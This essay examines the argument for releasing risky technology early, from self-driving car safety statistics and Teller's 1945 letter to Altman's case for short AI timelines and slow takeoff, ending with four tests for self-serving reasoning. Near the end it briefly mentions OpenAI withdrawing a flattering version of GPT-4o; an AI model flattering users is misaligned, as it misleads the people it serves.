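A regulator who wanted to release self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers would first have to know that they were. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or one per 92 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive three times that distance without a death, about 275 million miles, to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

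Most cars that are safer than human drivers would fail this test, which requires driving 275 million miles without a death. A car that is 10% safer would have only a 7% chance of passing, while one that is 90% safer would have a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that its cars are 20% safer. The same formula gives about 51 billion miles for cars that are 10% safer. The early-release policy therefore requires more evidence than anyone could collect before release.

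Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough to show that a self-driving car's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock recommended combining road tests with simulation, running pilot schemes before widespread use, and writing rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in.

### What Uber, Cruise and Tesla did

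In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but its software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and reduced the staff in each car from two people to one, and the person in this car was looking at a phone.

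Uber's self-driving cars had driven about three million miles when one of them killed someone. Human drivers average about 0.03 deaths over that distance, so a single death was a strong sign that something was wrong. It takes far fewer miles to find out that a car is dangerous than to show that it is safe. Uber had not put the car on sale, but that did not protect other people on the road.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, expanded quickly. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In October a car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how the Cruise car braked, then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company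 of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. But the crashes did not stop the industry. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, drove about four times as many driverless miles in 2024 as in 2023. California requires each company to have its own permit, so it could suspend Cruise and let Waymo keep driving. In gene therapy, by contrast, one trial's failure drove investors away from the whole field.

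Tesla released a weaker technology much more widely. In 2015 it began selling Autopilot, which steers and brakes but needs an attentive driver, and by late 2022 it had extended a more ambitious system to customers across North America. American regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot seemed to have played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers through a software update. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) says Tesla accounts for most American crash reports about driver-assistance systems, but explains this more by the size of its fleet than by a higher risk per mile.

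Tesla's experience gives reason to doubt that public use alone makes cars improve quickly. Its customers drove far more miles than Waymo's test fleet, but Waymo offered driverless rides to the public years earlier. The comparison is imperfect because the companies use different sensors and Tesla wants its system to work almost everywhere. Miles with an attentive driver also measure how safe the car and driver are together, which may be very different from how safe the car is alone. Outsiders can learn little from Tesla's newer robotaxi service because, as Understanding AI notes, the company redacts its crash descriptions.

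### Waymo's expansion

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It drove 74,000 driverless miles there that year and 20.9 million in 2024. It added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and by early 2026 it served the public in ten American cities, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026).

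Waymo cites RAND's research as a reason not to wait for perfect cars, but it has acted more in line with RAND's stricter policy. Its cars were already much more than 10% safer than human drivers while the service was still small. Its success is therefore evidence for expanding a good system gradually, and doesn't show much about what would have happened if a company had sold millions of cars only slightly safer than human drivers.

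Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It compares its cars with all human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. A peer-reviewed 2025 study by Waymo's researchers used similar methods to compare different types of crash. Teoh and colleagues, who work for a research institute funded by insurers, instead read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises another comparison that uses insurance claims and includes human drivers in newer cars, which have better safety equipment.

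| Source | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Difference for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 271.3 million | Drivers in the same areas | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Waymo's 2025 study | 56.7 million | Drivers in the same areas | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Drivers in the same urban areas | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
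| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Drivers of newer cars | 86% fewer claims for property damage, 90% fewer for injury |

Waymo's apparent safety advantage depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it concentrates on busy streets and includes an estimate of unreported crashes. But the rate for Waymo's own cars, 0.67, is still about half the lower human rate.

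Some of the difference in injuries comes from empty cars. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, nearly half of the Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside. The human drivers also include drunk and distracted people, so a sober, attentive driver might be much closer to Waymo's level. The results don't show that other companies' cars are as safe as Waymo's.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare its rate of deaths with that of human drivers. Its 271.3 million miles are almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's test, but the test requires that there be no deaths, whoever is to blame. A motorcyclist died in September 2025 after hitting the back of a turning Waymo and being thrown into the path of another car, according to Understanding AI. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, there would be about six fatal crashes over Waymo's total distance. Even if Waymo's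 cars had been in only two, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 6% chance of being in two or fewer.

### Learning from local failures

Most of Waymo's serious crashes now seem to be other people's fault. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place. In one case, a car not cleared for freeways mistakenly drove onto one and stopped in a traffic lane. Two vehicles collided as one tried to pass it, and a pickup truck fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

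A lesson from one crash can also cause a mistake in another. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a collision, following the crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. In November 2025, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had got out while the car was moving, then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes.

But these mistakes are unusually easy to learn from. A crash normally harms a few people in one place, and companies have to report it. Injuries are common enough for researchers to compare rates within a few years. A company can update the software in all its cars or take them off the road, and unlike a gene drive, a car can't copy itself. This limits how many more people the same fault can harm, though it doesn't help those already hurt. The containment and transfer premises are therefore well supported for ordinary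 crashes.

### When a whole fleet fails

Cars that share software can also fail together. In early April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Apollo Go had announced two months earlier that its cars had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. RAND's model also leaves out the possibility that terrorists hack self-driving cars and use them as weapons, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*.

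Miles driven are a poor measure of the evidence about fleet-wide failures. The rule of three assumes that each mile is a separate test, but if a fault or an attack can disable every car at once, a day on which 3,000 cars drive safely is closer to one test than to 3,000. By the same rule, six years without a fleet-wide disaster would show only that such disasters probably happen less than once every two years. Adding more cars provides more evidence about ordinary crashes but almost none about fleet-wide failures, and it puts more people at risk if the whole fleet fails.

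Kalra and Groves could accept some early deaths because earlier adoption saved many more people later. In their example, early release saves 520,000 more lives than waiting. If early release also carried a 1% chance of a failure that killed 52 million people, the expected deaths would cancel out that gain. No self-driving car could plausibly kill that many people, but some people fear that a strong AI system or an engineered pathogen could.

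## Where the argument has been used to justify going faster

Kalra and Groves argued that accepting some deaths now could prevent many more later. The physicist Edward Teller had reasoned similarly about nuclear weapons in July 1945, about two weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb. He did not sign his colleague Leo Szilard's petition to President Truman, which opposed using the bomb on Japan unless the United States first published its peace terms and gave Japan a chance to surrender.

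In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), Teller wrote that he saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon. He thought the only hope was to get rid of war, and that for this people had to know what the new weapons could do: "For this purpose actual combat use might even be the best thing."

The two published transcriptions of the letter agree on that sentence but differ elsewhere. *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein 2012) dates the letter 2 July and cites a copy in the Library of Congress, among the papers of Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory. The Atomic Archive website gives 4 July, which is also the date of Szilard's covering letter for the petition (1945). In Wellerstein's transcription, Teller would "keep working" if Szilard's moral objections convinced him, while in the other he would "quit working". "Quit" makes more sense in context and fits Wellerstein's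 own reading that a moral argument could have stopped Teller.

Teller said that he worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and that he would have felt it a great restraint not to go ahead. So he wanted the work to continue whether or not using the bomb would teach the world anything. But this doesn't show that he made up the argument as an excuse, since signing the petition would not have stopped his research. He sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter with a note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views, which could mean that he shared those views or that he wanted approval.

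Teller's accounts from decades later don't settle what he thought in 1945, and his letter from that year is better evidence. He told the Academy of Achievement that Oppenheimer had rejected Szilard's proposal, and that he had followed Oppenheimer's advice partly because it required no action. He said he regretted this. In his memoirs he wrote that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo.

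Some scientists also expected military use of the atomic bomb to improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported this view to the government in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*. They leaned towards it themselves and could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Another group warned that being the first to use the bomb would start an arms race and make international control harder to agree (quoted in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020).

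Teller's argument relies on the transfer premise and doesn't need the build-up or catch-up premises. Szilard also regarded the existing bombs as a weak version of what was coming, and his petition called them "only the first step". But the weak version killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the containment premise failed. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since, which fits Teller's hope, but the arms race still happened, and Teller became known as the father of the hydrogen bomb. A demonstration might have taught the same lesson with far fewer deaths. According to Wellerstein, nobody on the project put any technical effort into finding out whether it would.

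### Altman's safest combination

In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument to defend building powerful AI soon. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023), he sorted possible futures by whether AGI arrives soon or later and whether it then improves slowly or quickly. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He argued that if AGI came early, coordination would be easier and there would probably be less of a compute overhang to speed up the takeoff.

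The point about computing power resembles Shulman and Sandberg's, and it holds only if the first AGI needs nearly all the hardware its developers can get. A reader on LessWrong objected that developers still had plenty of room to use more. In that case, reaching AGI early can leave a larger overhang. Suppose AGI came from a training run that cost $100 million. A company with $10 billion could then pay for 100 times as much computing power, if the chips were for sale. If the run had cost $10 billion, the same company would have nothing left to spend.

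Hadshar and Lintz (2023) make the strongest case for Altman's position in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. Neither worked at OpenAI or fully accepted the position, but they tried to state it as Altman would. They agree that a late AGI with a slow takeoff would be safer still, but argue that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early. In 2023 a handful of Western companies led the field, most of them acknowledged the danger, and large training runs were hard to hide. Later there might be more companies, some of them Chinese or less cautious, and a moratorium might leave a stock of unused chips.

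The argument also depends on a month during takeoff being worth more than a month before it. Hadshar and Lintz give three reasons why it might be. Safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems and use each generation to help make the next one safe. Governments tend to respond to what already exists, so they would write their most useful rules after very powerful systems were in use. Ordinary people would also have time to get used to AI and learn how to counter its harms. If those months are valuable enough, a leading company should use up the available computing power as it goes, even though this brings AGI closer.

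Christiano defended his work on RLHF with the same trade of time now for time later. One reader of Hadshar and Lintz guessed that a six-month pause now would mean three fewer months later. Another guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as time now. If both are right, skipping the pause gives up six months now and gains three months during takeoff, which are as valuable for that research as 30 months now.

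A third reader imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, safety is so difficult that humanity has a 1% chance of surviving if companies hold back and none if they hurry. In the other, overhangs matter a great deal, and hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. On average, hurrying gives a 25% chance of survival and holding back gives 3%. But hurrying would still give better odds if the second world had only a 3% chance of being real, so the result comes almost entirely from the assumed jump from 5% to 50%. The same reader pointed out that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, since takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology.

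In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objected that the benefits of gradual release don't justify releasing models as fast as possible. He argued that a company that wanted society to adapt would release one model, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI was not waiting, since the Bing chatbot came only about ten weeks after ChatGPT and GPT-4 was due within months.

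Alexander also considered better arguments that OpenAI might have had in mind. One, which closely resembles Teller's, is that at some point an AI will do something frightening enough to make governments and companies cooperate, and it would be better for this to happen five years before the most dangerous systems arrive than five months before. Another is that a company should build a lead now and use it to work on safety later. A third is that research done now uses up the easy improvements in methods, so later progress would need more hardware, which is slow to build and hard to hide.

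All three arguments require that hurrying now gives us more time later, that the later time is worth much more than time now, and that companies and governments behave well when it comes. Alexander doubted each of these assumptions. Rivals had matched OpenAI's models within months, so its speed had not given it a lasting lead. Alignment researchers said existing models already kept them fully occupied, and one thought the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on.

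### The chip plan

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make AI chips. According to GZERO Media's *Sam Altman's chip ambitions*, the venture would add another major company to an industry prone to bottlenecks.

In Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that Altman was contradicting himself. A year earlier Altman had argued for building AGI before computing power became abundant, and now he was trying to make it abundant. Lovely did not expect him to raise $7 trillion, but noted that even 1% of that would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

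A rough calculation suggests the contradiction matters. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, building AGI six months sooner halves the hardware that exists when it arrives. A chip programme that doubled the world's stock would cancel that benefit. Doubling the stock would also shorten a year-long takeoff to about seven and a half months by the AI Futures Project's estimate, or about eight and a half by Gan's square-root rule.

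Some commenters defended Altman in an EA Forum discussion of Lovely's article. One thought he might sincerely believe that faster AI is good, a view someone could hold if they cared mainly about people alive today. Others replied that most people would not accept even a small risk of extinction to get the benefits sooner. Another commenter suggested that Altman wanted OpenAI to keep its lead so that it would have more control at the decisive moment, and that chips its rivals couldn't buy would help. But the planned factories seemed meant to supply the whole industry. Both defences give Altman a reason to want more chips, but neither reconciles the plan with a worry about overhangs.

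A better defence is that chips in constant use don't form an overhang. If every new chip goes straight into a working data centre, developers learn from each larger system as they build it, and progress can be smooth even when it is fast. This defence works well against the charge that the plan would create a stock of idle chips, but less well against Altman's own worry about takeoff. Once an AI can do the work of AI researchers, its developers can switch chips from serving customers to running copies of it, so more chips mean a faster takeoff even if none of them was ever idle.

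Altman did not raise $7 trillion, but OpenAI later made very large deals for computing power. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan with SoftBank and Oracle to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Lovely later put OpenAI's computing deals for 2025 at up to $1.5 trillion. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy computing power from the chipmaker Cerebras for a reported sum of more than $10 billion. These deals work against the scarcity of computing power that Altman's argument relied on, but they don't prove that he was insincere in 2023, because much of the spending is spread over many years and a company with hundreds of millions of users needs a lot of chips just to serve them.

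He may simply have changed his mind, as Lovely allowed. By March 2025, OpenAI no longer expected AGI to arrive in a sudden breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If progress is gradual anyway, a compute overhang is less worrying, and avoiding one is a weaker reason to hurry.

### A new meaning for "overhang"

In *Ending the Capability Overhang*, from January 2026, OpenAI used "overhang" to mean AI capabilities that its customers leave unused. When Altman described an overhang in 2023, the danger was that AI might improve too quickly for anyone to make it safe. OpenAI now presents the overhang as a lost opportunity, and its remedy is more use of its products. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI for Countries, which helps governments adopt AI in schools, health services and elsewhere. In *How countries can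 end the capability overhang* (2026), he warns that a few countries will pull ahead economically while others fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse.

The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as much of the model's reasoning as the typical subscriber, and people in leading countries use three times as much as those in lagging ones. These figures don't show how much of the model's ability remains unused. If every customer used the model as heavily as OpenAI's employees do, the gap between them would disappear, even if the model had abilities nobody had discovered. OpenAI acknowledges the measure is an imperfect proxy.

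heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes a blunter criticism, that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI. It adds that the figures can't show that heavier use makes anyone more productive. OpenAI reports, for example, that 19% of active users of its business product have never tried data analysis, but some of them may have no data to analyse.

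OpenAI says the gap is growing because innovation outpaces adoption. Slower innovation would therefore narrow the gap too, but the company proposes only faster adoption. It also promotes new data centres in Argentina, Australia and Norway, which add to the computing power that could speed up a takeoff.

Wider use could still reduce risk by showing the public and governments what AI can already do. It is also compatible with slower development, as the pacing proposals of 2026 assume. But OpenAI's report makes an economic case for wider use, not a safety case, and a reader who remembers Altman's post could easily mistake one for the other.

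### Four tests

Sincere people and people looking for an excuse can make the overhang argument in the same words. Four questions help to tell them apart.

1. *Does the speaker also favour limiting the input that accumulates?* Someone who fears a large stock of chips should not want to enlarge it.
2. *Does the speaker name a point at which to slow down?* The argument gives up time now for more valuable time later, so somebody has to plan to use the later time.
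3. *Does the speaker act on what early use reveals?* Lessons protect nobody if developers ignore them.
4. *Would the speaker gain from speed anyway?* If so, the speaker might make the argument whether or not it was true.

| | Limits the input? | Names a point to slow down? | Acts on early use? | Gains from speed anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teller, 1945 | No | No | Partly: he wanted the facts made public, but went on to build stronger bombs | Yes, in interesting work |
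| Altman and OpenAI, from 2023 | In words, while buying more chips | Only loosely | Often, but sometimes late | Yes, commercially |
| OpenAI's 2026 report | No | No | It deals with how much people use AI, not with harms | Yes, commercially |

Altman deserves some credit on the first test. He wrote in 2023 that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. As Hadshar and Lintz note, he and two colleagues also suggested capping how much the best AI could improve each year. Companies don't usually propose limits on their own products. But without a limit on chips as well, these proposals would have let an overhang build up.

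On the second test, Altman wrote of slowing down "at critical junctures" and of changing OpenAI's plans if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, but he did not say how to recognise either moment. OpenAI's charter is more specific. It commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, for example one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander called this a great start but asked who would judge the chances, and wanted firmer triggers.

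OpenAI's record on the third test is mixed. It withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days and stopped some training after the Hugging Face breach, but it had missed warnings before both incidents. The fourth test has become harder to pass because OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns when it restructured in 2025. In 2023 Altman had cited that cap as protection against the temptation to take dangerous risks for profit.

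Some readers of Altman's post suspected from the start that he was justifying what he already wanted to do. One commenter cited OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 as evidence that the company was trying not to speed up the race. But OpenAI did not wait the extra six months its forecasters had considered, which weakens that evidence. It would also be odd for a company to avoid speeding up AI if it believed short timelines were safest.

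The same questions apply to other people. Hadshar and Lintz had nothing obvious to gain from defending OpenAI's strategy, and they listed the assumptions under which it would fail. Christiano had worked on RLHF and so had a reason to think it harmless, but he also said that faster AI progress had become harmful, which someone looking for an excuse would be unlikely to admit. Anthropic has specified waiting periods in days, but it earns more by moving quickly, and its chief executive's proposals on chips are aimed at China. Advocates of delay can also have interests. For example, a company that has fallen behind would gain from a pause that stopped only the leaders.

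A self-serving argument can still be sound. If a company would call speed safe whether or not it was, its claim isn't evidence either way, but other people can check the argument. Kalra's family tie to the self-driving industry, for example, doesn't stop anyone from redoing RAND's calculation. Altman's argument holds up less well when checked, because it depends on computing power being scarce when AGI arrives, and OpenAI is spending heavily to make it plentiful.
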